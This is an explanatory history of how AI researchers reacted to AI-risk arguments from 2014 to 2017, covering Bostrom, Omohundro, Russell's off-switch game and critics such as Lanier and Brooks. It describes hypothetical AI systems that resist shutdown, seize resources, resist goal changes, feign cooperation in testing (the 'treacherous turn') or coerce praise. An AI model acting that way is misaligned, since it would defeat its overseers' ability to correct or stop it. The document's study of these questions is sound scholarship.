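# How mainstream AI researchers reacted to claims of AI risk, 2014–2017

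## The claims about AI risk and the research field they reached in 2014

The claims about AI risk were that artificial intelligence (AI) more capable than people could escape human control and do catastrophic harm, up to human extinction. The idea is nearly as old as the electronic computer. Alan Turing wrote that people should at some stage expect machines to take control, a line that Muehlhauser and Bostrom quoted in *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014). For decades, hardly anyone thought about the idea except a few mathematicians, philosophers and science-fiction writers. In 2014 a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and a series of remarks by the entrepreneur Elon Musk brought it into the newspapers, and reporters started asking the people who built AI systems whether they were worried. Several prominent researchers said no, and some said yes. The argument they were answering was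 much more specific than most of the press coverage.

### The argument

The argument for AI risk starts from the possibility that machines will come to exceed human ability. The statistician Irving John Good gave the best-known reason to expect this in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). A machine that far surpassed every intellectual activity of any person, however clever, would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good was hopeful, and opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*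 (1959), he had allowed for either utopia or extermination, and thought the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

The argument does not strictly require an intelligence explosion. If machines overtake people slowly, the remaining steps still apply, though people would have more time to notice and fix mistakes. Muehlhauser and Bostrom treat a sudden transition as something that makes the risk worse. Showing that runaway self-improvement is unlikely therefore weakens the argument but does not refute it.

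In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. He called this the orthogonality thesis. It implies that a machine would not necessarily work out what is worth wanting just because it was clever enough. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and such skill can serve any end. A brilliant machine could care only about counting the grains of sand on a particular island. Bostrom considered the objection that there are moral facts which motivate anyone who fully grasps them. He answered that, even if there are, a system might plan superbly but lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

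The thesis is only about which minds are possible, and engineers build a tiny selection of those. To argue that the danger was practical, Bostrom also had to claim that a machine with a simple goal, such as calculating digits of pi, is easier to build than one with human-like values, and he gave little argument for this.

Steve Omohundro, a researcher at Self-Aware Systems in Palo Alto, supplied the step that readers found most surprising. *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. The robot can't play while it is off, so being unplugged would serve its goal less well than staying on. A robot able to work that out has a reason to stop people from unplugging it, even if nobody programmed it to value its survival and it feels nothing. Omohundro applied the same reasoning to other behavior. The robot also has reason to acquire resources and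 improve its algorithms, because both would help it play better chess, and to resist a change of goal, because it would then play less. He called these tendencies drives and wrote that they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

Bostrom adopted the idea, renamed it instrumental convergence and objected to the word "drive", which suggests an inner urge. He observed that nobody has a drive to fill in a tax return, yet most people do it because not doing it would get in the way of nearly everything else they want. Omohundro made an exception for "perverse" goals, such as the goal of turning oneself off. Bostrom made the more important qualification that a machine among rivals of similar power, or one without an efficient way to turn raw matter into something useful, may lose more than it gains by grabbing resources. The reasoning leads to unlimited acquisition most clearly for a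 machine with no serious competitor, so the most extreme version of the danger depends on one system getting far ahead of the rest.

If people give a machine slightly the wrong objective, a mismatch now usually called value misalignment, it could do enormous harm by pursuing that objective with great skill and resisting correction. Bostrom's usual example is a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips. He told the journalist Kathleen Miles in August 2014 that it would do better with no humans around, because humans might switch it off and because their bodies contain atoms that could become paper clips. In *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, Miles asked why the output couldn't be capped at 100 clips a day for ten days. Bostrom replied that the machine would then maximise the probability of having made exactly that number. It could recount the clips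 or build a better counting apparatus, perhaps the size of a planet, and it would still have a reason to remove anyone able to interrupt. A kinder goal could also go wrong, since a machine told to make people happy might put electrodes into their brains.

None of this requires an AI to be malicious or conscious, a point that many of the replies in the following years got wrong.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* came out in Britain in July 2014 and in the United States that September (Chen, 2014, *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*). Bostrom uses "superintelligence" to mean an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every field. His argument about testing should have bothered working engineers most. In an extract published as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, he imagines decades in which smarter systems prove safer,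 as self-driving cars crash less and military robots hit fewer bystanders. Researchers then test a much more general system in a closed environment, find it cooperative and let it out. But a weak machine with a bad goal would also cooperate, since misbehaving early would get it shut down. Bostrom called the point at which it becomes strong enough to stop cooperating the "treacherous turn". If he was right, a good test record is weak evidence that a sufficiently capable system is safe. A sceptic could fairly object that the same reasoning makes the claim very hard to refute by experiment.

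The two men drew different practical conclusions. Omohundro wanted a science of goal-driven systems and wrote in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) that he had seen no evidence that designing safe goals was extremely hard. Bostrom told Miles that the control problem, how to keep a machine more capable than its makers acting as they intend, was extremely difficult but not impossible. By his count, "maybe six people" worked on it full time. He said a sane and coordinated humanity would postpone superintelligence until it had a solution, but he saw no way to pause.

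These arguments were deduced from idealised agents. No machine in 2014 was general enough to show whether real systems would behave like Omohundro's chess robot, so researchers who preferred experiments to thought experiments had little to test.

### The field in 2014

Funders had twice made deep cuts to their support for AI after results fell short of grand predictions. Researchers call these periods AI winters. One came in the 1970s, when the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a damning report for Britain's Science Research Council and American military funders also lost patience. Another began in the late 1980s, when the market collapsed for expert systems (programs that encode specialists' knowledge as rules) and for the expensive computers that ran them. For years afterwards, some researchers avoided the term "artificial intelligence" when describing their own work. Researchers still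 remembered the winters when the claims about AI risk reached them, but whether fear of another one shaped what they said about risk is a separate question.

By 2014 the mood was very different because of deep learning, or machine learning with many-layered neural networks. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered such a network in ImageNet, a contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. The right answer was missing from the network's five best guesses for about 15 percent of the pictures, compared with about 26 percent for the runner-up. Companies quickly adopted deep learning. Miles's article lists Google, Microsoft, Baidu and Twitter among its users, and notes that Google had bought the AI company DeepMind earlier in 2014 and set up a safety and ethics board along with the purchase.

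Most researchers had not expected this progress, as the Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman pointed out in his slides *Intelligence Explosion*. He noted that the core ideas dated from the mid-1980s but had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. Many researchers had meanwhile given up on neural networks. For fifty years people had written programs for reasoning and planning on the assumption that something else would handle sight and hearing. Selman described even Stanley, the celebrated self-driving car of 2005, as driving "blind". Now perception was starting to work, and he expected that combining it with the older techniques would be a "game changer". The surprise was perhaps a reason to give less weight to experts' doubts about fast progress, or perhaps a reason to give little weight to anyone's forecasts, including Bostrom's.

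Day to day, though, the work was narrow. A team would train one system to label images and another to transcribe speech, and neither system could do both. As an example of what was still out of reach, Selman used a sentence he credited to Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI, in which a large ball crashes through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam". Any reader knows that "it" is the table. Selman listed that kind of common sense among the field's "important unknowns". A machine that schemes to protect its power supply could seem very remote to a researcher trying to get a computer to understand that sentence.

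Omohundro had expected colleagues to agree that there was an issue and start working on it. Instead, he recalled in 2016, people in his audiences stood up red in the face and shouted that economics doesn't describe intelligence. Others told him that he was anthropomorphising, or that his reasoning held only for evolved creatures or emotional ones. This is one side's recollection, and the angriest listeners are the easiest to remember. But if he reports those objections accurately, they don't apply to his argument, because the chess example involves neither evolution nor emotion.

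### The AAAI panel of 2008–2009

The field had already given something like an official answer. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main scientific society for AI, set up a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures and chaired it with Selman. AAAI lists 25 members, including the two chairs. Etzioni, Andrew Ng and Thomas Dietterich were members, and all three later responded in public to the warnings of 2014. The terms of reference required the panel to respond to concerns about "loss of human control of computer-based intelligences" and mentioned Good's intelligence explosion and the "singularity" described by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge.

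After months of discussion by email and phone, the panel met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA. The chairs limited the comparison, writing in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) that the biologists had faced urgent and fast-moving developments, whereas AI scientists openly called their own progress somewhat disappointing.

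Much of the panel's work concerned nearer-term issues. One subgroup looked at privacy, at making machine reasoning easier for people to follow, and at criminals or hostile governments who might build malware that learns about its targets. Another considered legal liability for the decisions of autonomous systems and the psychological effects of machines that simulate emotion. The subgroup on "Pace, Concerns, Control", led by David McAllester, considered long-term fears. Horvitz and Selman reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". The group suggested outreach to tell the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explain why scientists felt comfortable.

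The panel chairs' report is about as good a record as one could hope for of what leading researchers thought in 2009, but it is much weaker evidence that they were right. The chairs reported no vote. More importantly, they recommended sharing the rationale for the scientists' comfort but never gave it. They described the worry about losing control as something out of popular novels and films. The report doesn't address the argument in Omohundro's February 2008 paper that harmless goals can produce harmful behaviour. It was an interim report, and it was still titled *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* when a 2012 book reprinted it.

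Despite their scepticism, panel members agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, and some wanted "intelligence explosion" defined so that people could study how likely one was. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) traces that long-running project back to the panel. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists a New York Times article of 25 July 2009 whose headline, "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man", may not have reassured the public.

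In later slides, Selman recalled that the warnings in 2009 came from outside AI and struck the panel as too alarmist. Five years later, he saw a change of sentiment among "a good fraction" of AI researchers, but no consensus on what to do. He gave no figure for that fraction.

### The warnings of 2014

Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, did more than anyone to bring the subject to a mass audience. In June 2014 he told CNBC that he invested in AI companies partly to keep an eye on the technology, as The Conversation recounted that autumn. On the weekend of 2–3 August he recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) reproduced a second tweet, in which he hoped that humans were not just "the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence".

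Musk made his best-remembered remark on 24 October, at a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014), he was answering a question from the audience when he guessed that AI was humanity's biggest existential threat. *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'* (Kedmey, 2014) quoted him as saying, "With artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon." He also called for international regulatory oversight, which attracted less notice. In a comment that appeared briefly on the website Edge in November, Musk put the risk of "something seriously dangerous" within five years, or ten at most. SlashGear's *Elon Musk's Private Warning On AI* reported that he had meant the comment to stay private. The physicist Stephen Hawking, who had spoken about the dangers of AI before Musk's August tweets, repeated his warning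 to the BBC in December.

These statements differed from the argument in ways that affected the replies. Musk's demon implied ill will, which Bostrom's paper-clip machine does not have. The five-year estimate was also Musk's own. Nothing in Good, Omohundro or *Superintelligence* leads to such a date, and in his interview with Miles that August, Bostrom was planning around the possibility that superintelligence would arrive only in the second half of the century. A researcher could therefore have good reason to reject what Musk said without having answered Bostrom's argument.

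### Who counts as mainstream

In this report, a mainstream researcher is someone with standing in AI, machine learning or robotics, regardless of their view of the risk. This definition excludes Bostrom, Musk and Hawking. It includes both Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook, who took the risk seriously, and Ng, who did not.

People disputed the label because it affected whose views counted as expert. Horvitz and Selman had contrasted a panel of experts with lay people, futurists and science-fiction authors, and anyone who divides people that way will find the experts sceptical almost by definition. The division doesn't fit the history well. Good held a post at the Atlas Computer Laboratory when he described the intelligence explosion. Omohundro presented his work on AI drives at an AI conference in 2008, although it was the first one on artificial general intelligence,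 a goal that many academics then considered slightly disreputable. DeepMind made the boundary even harder to draw, because its founders openly pursued the same goal and by 2014 were doing so inside Google with some of the most accomplished machine-learning researchers in the world.

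## Stuart Russell's public case for taking the risk seriously, 2014–2017

Stuart Russell of Berkeley was much harder for AI researchers to dismiss as an outsider than Bostrom, a philosopher, or Musk, an entrepreneur. He and Peter Norvig, by then director of research at Google, had written *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook, which about 1,200 universities were using by 2013.

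### The textbook's passages on success

The book's first edition appeared in 1995 with a final section titled "What If We Do Succeed?". In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell recalls that the section pointed to possible good and bad outcomes and reached no firm conclusion. The third edition (2010) had a longer and darker treatment. *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk, reproduces much of it. Russell and Norvig list six risks. They give a paragraph or two each to job losses, too much or too little leisure, people losing their sense of being unique, misuse, and a loss of accountability. The sixth risk, that success in AI might mean the end of the human race, takes up three and a half pages.

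Russell and Norvig ask there whether an AI system is more dangerous than ordinary software, and give three ways it might be. It could misjudge the state of the world, as a missile defence system would if it detected an attack that wasn't happening and launched a counterattack. It could have the wrong utility function, the formula that scores outcomes and so determines which ones the system pursues. If the formula rewards reducing human suffering, the best score comes from having no people, because people will always find some way to suffer. Finally, a system that learns could develop into something its designers never intended. Russell and Norvig consider this the most serious possibility, and discuss Good's intelligence explosion under it.

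They also explained why fixing a machine's values once and for all would not solve the problem. If engineers in 1800 had built a powerful machine with the morals of their day, it would now be fighting to bring back slavery. But a machine that revises its own values might learn that people think it fine to kill insects because insect brains are so primitive, and decide that it may kill people because human brains are primitive compared with its own. They cited Omohundro's chess program and a similar example from Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, in which a program built to solve the Riemann hypothesis takes over the Earth's resources to make supercomputers. They concluded only that a program able to learn and alter itself needs safeguards, even if it is only meant to play chess.

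So a student who reached chapter 26 had met much of Bostrom's argument four years before *Superintelligence*. But the chapter was on philosophy and came near the end of a very long book, so a lecturer short of time could easily leave it out.

### How Russell changed his mind

Russell wrote his first chess program at school in 1975 and was, by his own description, a straightforward techno-optimist in his youth. In *Defining Intelligence* (Russell 2017), an interview for the website Edge, he says that by 1994 he could see there was an issue of control, but didn't yet understand exactly why people would fail to control the systems they built. To see the issue, he says, you only had to imagine being a gorilla and ask whether your ancestors should have produced humans. In the late 1990s he ran a workshop called "The Big Picture" and came away thinking that most people in the field weren't interested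 in the long-term effects of major advances. By 2013 he was convinced that the issue belonged in the mainstream and was "possibly the most important question facing humanity".

Russell gave part of the explanation in early 2014. Progress had accelerated in many areas of AI and the commercial incentives had become immense, so the case for putting the question off was weaker than it had been five or ten years earlier. I infer from his citations that the rest came from Omohundro's 2008 paper, which gave him a reason to think control might fail, something he had lacked in 1994.

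Russell raised the question with AI researchers before he took it to the public. The Future of Humanity Institute (2013), Bostrom's institute at Oxford, announced that Russell would moderate a panel on 9 August 2013 at the main international AI conference, held that year in Beijing. The panellists included Henry Kautz, a recent president of AAAI, and Sebastian Thrun, who had developed Google's driverless car. In *The Future of AI*, his slides for the panel, Russell wrote that success would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. That November he spoke to a mostly retired audience at an art gallery in Dulwich, south London. He listed five candidates for the biggest event in humanity's future, including extinction, immortality and a visit from aliens, and argued that the biggest would be superintelligent AI. In his book, he traces the line about the last event to the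 Dulwich talk, but it was already in his Beijing slides three months earlier.

### The conversation with GiveWell

On 28 February 2014 Russell spoke to GiveWell, an American charity evaluator that was investigating the social implications of AI research. GiveWell's summary of his points, *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), is the best contemporary evidence of what he thought could be done.

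He told them the main obstacle was that researchers had no technical framework for working on the problem. As a small, cheap remedy, he proposed that about a dozen researchers go on a retreat for a week or two. He thought it would then probably take a few years to publish a framework and get some useful technical results, after which government science funders might pay for a full programme. He considered earlier funding conceivable but unlikely.

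Russell was much less sure how to solve the problem. Nobody knew how to write a utility function that would never lead to an unacceptable decision. Training a machine with rewards doesn't avoid this difficulty, because the designer still has to define the condition that triggers the reward, and Bostrom's paper-clip argument applies to that condition too. Child-rearing was the only available model for getting an intelligent system to behave reasonably among people, and Russell called it far from perfect. He also discussed verification. A powerful theorem-prover, a program that only checks whether propositions are valid, might be able to determine whether the design of a superintelligent agent was safe. But someone would first have to define a safe design formally, and experts disagreed about whether that was possible.

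Russell also gave GiveWell his general view of why the field paid so little attention to long-term risk. For years, he said, the idea had been associated with science fiction and a fringe of the AI community that usually lacked strong technical credentials. Researchers sometimes took claims of risk as an attack on their field by people who feared technology. They were also busy with current projects, and the field had no single international organisation to give guidance on ethics. Russell thought his colleagues had misunderstood their own interests. Society would tolerate advanced AI, like nuclear power, only if it seemed safe, so a reckless deployment would deprive the field of the benefits it was working for.

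### The article with Hawking, Tegmark and Wilczek

Seven weeks later, Russell reached a far larger audience with an article about *Transcendence*, a new film in which anti-AI activists shoot a Berkeley AI professor, played by Johnny Depp. Russell saw the film because National Public Radio had asked to interview him about it. He wrote the article with Stephen Hawking and the MIT physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. The Huffington Post published it on 19 April, and the Independent printed a version on 1 May. Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Stephen Hawking*, wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be a mistake, and "potentially our worst mistake in history".

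Russell and his co-authors began with the nearer risks of autonomous weapons and economic dislocation, then turned to later machines that could out-invent human researchers and manipulate human leaders. They wrote that AI's short-term effect depends on who controls it, and its long-term effect on whether anyone can. They named four non-profit institutes as almost the only places doing serious research on the problem. They argued that people were treating AI roughly as if aliens had said they would arrive in a few decades and humanity had replied, "call us when you get here".

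The Independent's headline began with Hawking's name, but the article's two most memorable passages came from Russell's talks. His talk in Beijing had included the line about the biggest and perhaps last event, and his talk in Dulwich had included the alien message. He later wrote that the article publicly committed him to the view that his own field posed a potential risk to his own species.

The article's argument was thin. It argued that superhuman machines were possible because no physical law prevents matter from computing better than a brain does, and it listed what they might be able to do. It didn't explain why they would do any of it. A sceptical researcher who read only this article would have found little reason to worry beyond the frightening list and the eminence of its four authors, three of whom were physicists.

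### The Edge comment and the variable nobody mentioned

Russell was one of 18 people whose comments Edge published on *The Myth Of AI*, a November 2014 piece on the site by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014). Lanier argued that the fear of machines taking over was a kind of religion that had attached itself to a branch of engineering. He wrote that if someone found a way to print cheap assassination drones, it would make no difference whether terrorists or an algorithm sent them out, because the problem would be the drones themselves.

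He complained that many of the others were answering bad arguments, such as blunt appeals to Moore's law, and ignoring those of Omohundro and Bostrom. The main concern, he wrote, was "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". By quality he meant how well a decision's expected results score on the utility function supplied by a human designer. He then restated Omohundro's and Bostrom's points about mistaken goals and machines that protect themselves and gather resources.

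Russell also argued from the mathematics of optimisation that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it controls will often push the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those others, the result may be very undesirable.

For example, suppose a machine divides 100 units of water a day between a farm and a village, and its only objective is the farm's harvest. If the farm gets x units, the harvest is 10√x, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. The farm harvests about 71 with 50 units, 90 with 81, and 100 with all 100. The last 19 units add only 10 to the harvest and leave the village with nothing, but the machine gives them to the farm anyway because its objective doesn't include the village's water. It would give up any amount of something its objective leaves out for even a tiny gain in something the objective includes. If the objective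 were 10√x + 10√y, with y as the village's share, the best plan would be to give each 50 units.

The obvious fix is a rule that the village must keep at least 30 units, but the machine then leaves it exactly 30. The rule also protects only what someone remembered to include, so the river might still run dry.

Russell's "often" is an important qualification, because a machine has no reason to change a variable when doing so doesn't help its objective. The village loses its water because it shares a supply with the farm. For a machine that controls one valve, few things are connected to the objective, and somebody can reset the valve. A much more capable machine could find a use for almost anything, and if Omohundro was right, it would also have a reason to prevent the reset. The optimisation point explains why the plan is bad, but not why people might be unable to correct it, which depends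 on Omohundro's point.

Part of Russell's comment works as a reply to Lanier's point about drones, although Russell didn't discuss them. A decision-maker connected to the internet would have access to billions of screens and most of the world's infrastructure, so it might not need anyone to build drones for it.

Russell said that the argument required only a convincing case for a "more-than-infinitesimal possibility" of disaster, not proof. That is a low standard, and a sceptic could object that many strange scenarios meet it. But he didn't ask for much on that basis. He thought regulation of basic research was infeasible and misdirected, and wanted the field to change its goal from pure intelligence to intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values". CSER's *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014), from the Cambridge centre on existential risk that he advised,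 repeated his comparison with nuclear fusion, where containing the reaction is an ordinary part of the research.

### Machines that are uncertain what people want

Calling a system "provably aligned" requires a precise statement of what is to be proved. In 2016 Russell and three Berkeley colleagues, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel, offered a mathematical one called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns to maximise a reward that its designer has specified. In inverse reinforcement learning, it observes someone's behaviour and infers what reward would explain it. In the cooperative version, a person and a machine play a game in which both get the same reward, but only the person knows what produces it. The machine does best by finding out what the person wants and helping them get it, so the person has a reason to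 teach it.

Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of *Human Compatible* uses Bostrom's paper clip example to explain the idea. A conventional machine treats the instruction to make paper clips as its goal, while Russell's machine treats it as evidence about a goal that it can only estimate. If the machine thinks its owner probably means "bend this metal rod" but might conceivably mean "convert the planet", it asks. If it starts turning the owner's dog into paper clips and the owner lunges for the switch, the lunge is also evidence about the goal, which gives the machine a reason to let the owner turn it off.

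The change also removes a machine's incentive to extort praise. If its reward is hearing "thank you", a powerful enough machine could get a lot of reward by holding its owner at gunpoint. It has no reason to do this if it treats the words only as evidence that it has done what the owner wanted.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, also from 2016, the same four researchers focused on a machine's incentive to keep people from switching it off. Omohundro's chess robot had a reason to stop people from unplugging it, and the game shows when uncertainty removes that reason. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a human decide whether to switch it off.

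Suppose the machine estimates that an action has a 0.8 probability of being worth +10 to the human and a 0.2 probability of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the machine defers, the human allows the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad, so the average payoff is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. A machine designed only to maximize the human's payoff therefore does better by leaving the off switch alone, without a separate rule requiring it to.

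This result depends on the human always making the right choice and on the machine being uncertain. The table shows the effect of varying both. The error rate is the chance that the human blocks a good action or allows a bad one.

| Machine's probability that the action is good | Human's error rate | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.80 | 25% | 4 | 5 |
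| 0.80 | 50% | 4 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 9.7 | 9.9 |
| 0.99 | 5% | 9.7 | 9.4 |

At the original odds, deferring is better as long as the human errs less than a third of the time. But when the machine is 99 percent sure, it should, by its own calculation, go ahead without permission even if the human errs just 5 percent of the time.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, whose critique *Book Review* recommends to technical readers, objected roughly that uncertainty makes a machine defer only while it still expects to learn something from the human. Once it has learned all it can, it no longer has that reason to leave its off switch alone. A machine that really does know what people want wouldn't need an off switch, but people want one mainly for cases where the machine is wrongly confident that it knows.

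The machine could easily become confident and wrong. It has to start with a range of guesses about what people might want, and it can't learn a preference outside that range. The review takes an example from Russell's book in which a machine has excellent evidence that someone values paper clips at 80 cents, when they actually value them at 80 cents on weekends and 12 cents on weekdays. If the machine never considered that preferences might depend on the day, no amount of evidence will correct its mistake. But if it considers every possible pattern, it can't generalise from anything it sees. Russell conceded in the book that there was "no working example" of a system that solves this, though he thought current machine learning contained the general idea.

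I think the off-switch game is an advance on the argument of 2014, because it turns a worry about machines resisting shutdown into a calculation that other researchers can check and challenge. But the result applies to an idealised machine that already has the right kind of goal, and it doesn't tell engineers how to give a real system that goal.

### Interviews, talks and the response of colleagues

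Russell spent much of the next few years explaining all this to people outside the field. In a 2015 interview with the journal Science, *Artificial intelligence. Fears of an AI pioneer*, one of his chief concerns was that AI systems could be given full control of military drones and weapons. He had raised this concern that April at a United Nations meeting in Geneva. *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask* (Quanta Magazine, 2020) mentions that he gave a TED talk on the dangers of AI in 2017. He also became director of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI.

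The Edge interview, published in February 2017, is the fullest statement of his views from this period. He said that superintelligence would take more than one breakthrough and didn't claim that it was close, but he worried about the time needed to prepare. If such systems were five or six years away, he said, people wouldn't have a solution to the control problem. He thought the alternative, slowing AI down or ruling out certain kinds of system, would be extremely difficult because so much money was at stake. He compared this with global warming, where he thought the right time to start developing wind and solar power had been a century or more earlier, before the world became tied to fossil fuels.

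How colleagues received Russell is harder to establish, since much of the evidence comes from him. They did give him a hearing, for example on the Beijing panel, but by his account few of them took up the question. In the interview, he wondered whether this was inertia, or whether they were too busy moving the technology forward to think about where it was going, and then asked, "Or am I just wrong?" He said he was always checking, but that the arguments he had been through for ignoring the problem failed in such straightforward ways that he took them for a defensive reaction. That explanation is tempting for someone sure of his case, and it should carry little weight without evidence from the colleagues themselves. Russell also answered the arguments, including in a published reply to Oren Etzioni in 2016.

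By then Russell was losing patience. The first report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which Horvitz had traced back to the AAAI panel, said that there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". Russell told Edge that the report was basically denying that human-level AI was possible, and that if this was the AI community's official position, "they should all just resign". His paraphrase went further than the report's sentence, which was about superhuman robots and included the word "probably". Horvitz, who had set up the study, was the first person Russell had suggested when GiveWell asked who else to talk to about the risks.

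## The first rebuttals by AI and robotics researchers, November 2014 to January 2015

Russell told Edge that the arguments he had heard for ignoring the problem failed in straightforward ways. Several of those arguments were published over about ten weeks. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had run MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, posted an essay in the second week of November 2014. Lanier published his on Edge on 14 November, and Oren Etzioni published one in December. In January 2015 Brooks and Peter Norvig, Russell's co-author, answered Edge's annual question, "What do you think about machines that think?"

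Lanier was responding to Musk and Hawking, and Brooks to high-profile people "who are in tech but not AI". Both argued mainly against what newspapers had printed, which could differ greatly from Bostrom's argument.

### Lanier's drones

Lanier knew the technology, having been chief scientist of a company that Google bought to get into face recognition. He thought it would be ridiculous to tell anyone not to study deep learning, but he objected to the mythology around it.

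Lanier's printed assassination drones would kill people in the same way whether terrorists sent them out or an algorithm took over the 3-D printers to do so. He concluded that the harm comes from the actuator, the device that acts on the world, and that policy should deal with actuators. He said that preventing AI from ever happening would have nothing to do with the real problem.

Lanier's argument works only because he made the two attacks identical. Bostrom was worried about a controller that could do things people can't, and the example rules that out from the start. Yet the algorithm in it gets its own drones by seizing printers, which suggests that the controller matters. A footnote to MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) gave the best reply, comparing Lanier's view to thinking that humans rule the planet because of their actuators and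 not their intelligence. Chimpanzees also have good hands, so hands alone can't explain human dominance. Lanier's advice does make sense for weapons that people already know how to misuse, and controls on killer drones would be worth having whether a person or an AI sent them.

Lanier also argued that believing in AI was already doing harm. Translation software, for example, matches phrases against the work of millions of human translators, and needs new examples every day because slang and current events change. Companies can more easily avoid paying the translators if they present the software as a freestanding intelligence. He may well have been right, but that doesn't affect whether a much more capable machine would be dangerous. His comparison with religion, in which a coming superintelligence plays the part of a god at the end of days, doesn't affect this either. It might explain why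 people believe the claim, but they could believe it for bad reasons and still be right.

Lanier had a better point about forecasts. Some people argued that scientists would soon understand the whole brain because their understanding of it was growing exponentially. He answered that nobody can know scientists will finish soon, however fast their progress accelerates, without knowing how much they have left to learn.

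### What MIRI said it was not claiming

Edge's editor, John Brockman, invited comments of up to 500 words on Lanier's piece. Of the 18 contributors, only Brooks and Russell were AI or robotics researchers by profession, so the exchange is a poor guide to opinion in the field. It is more useful as a collection of objections that clever people raised when they first heard the claim. On 18 November MIRI replied to three of these objections and added that some contributors had probably not had time to read *Superintelligence*.

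The physicist Lee Smolin objected that the people worried about AI seemed to offer only a prediction based on Moore's law, the steady growth in the power of computer chips. MIRI replied that it made no such prediction, that progress had been fast in some parts of AI and slow in others, and that most parts had no good measure to extrapolate from. It cited a survey of the most-cited living AI scientists, whose median answers gave human-level AI a 10 percent chance by 2024, 50 percent by 2050 and 90 percent by 2070. MIRI summarised this as researchers largely expecting the issue to arise in the second half of the century, which isn't quite right, since the 50 percent answer makes an earlier date just as likely. But its main point still holds, because MIRI and Bostrom put more weight on later dates than those scientists did.

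The psychologist Steven Pinker asked why superhumanly intelligent robots would want to depose their masters. He thought people were projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He also argued that being smart is not the same as wanting something. MIRI pointed out that this second point is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, so Pinker had offered one of the argument's own premises as a rebuttal. MIRI answered his question with Bostrom's point about instrumental goals, which Pinker hadn't discussed.

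MIRI overstated its case when it wrote that taking over the world is a really good idea for almost any goal a superhuman AI could have. Bostrom's 2012 version of the argument had made an exception for machines with rivals of similar power.

Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, couldn't see what an AI would gain by making itself unalterable. MIRI answered with the same reason that Omohundro's chess robot has for resisting a change of goal, but made an exception for an agent that trusts whoever is making the change to do a better job than it could. Kelly had also written that, as far as he could tell, no AI had yet made a decision its creators regretted. As a counterexample, MIRI cited the automated trading algorithms that nearly bankrupted Knight Capital before anyone could react. That contradicts Kelly's claim if trading programs count as AI, but a fast and expensive malfunction is very different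 from a machine protecting its goals.

MIRI's list didn't deal with consciousness, which Russell dismissed as beside the point in his comment on Lanier. Not all the contributors were hostile. Pamela McCorduck, who had written a history of AI, agreed with Bostrom that the perils were as real as the benefits.

### Brooks on intention and distance

Brooks had the most practical experience with machines that move among people. His previous company, iRobot, made the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and his company at the time, Rethink Robotics, made a factory robot called Baxter. In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (Robohub, 2014), he began by saying that a malevolent AI would have to intend harm, understand the world directly, understand people well enough to outwit them, and have hands or tools that could manipulate objects better than theirs.

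He then argued that existing machines had almost none of this. Deep learning could find cats in videos without any understanding that cats are more like dogs than salamanders. He thought the Roomba perhaps had the most intention of any robot in use, since it would circle a dirty patch until it no longer detected dirt rattling inside it. But it treated a person like any other obstacle and had no concept of houses. Brooks also didn't expect faster computers to supply the missing abilities. People had flown winged aircraft for over a century before researchers got one to land on a branch, and they did it by working out the mathematics of stalling. He thought each ability on his list would need much harder innovations than that. He concluded that malevolent AI was most likely centuries away and that worrying about it was "an immense waste of time".

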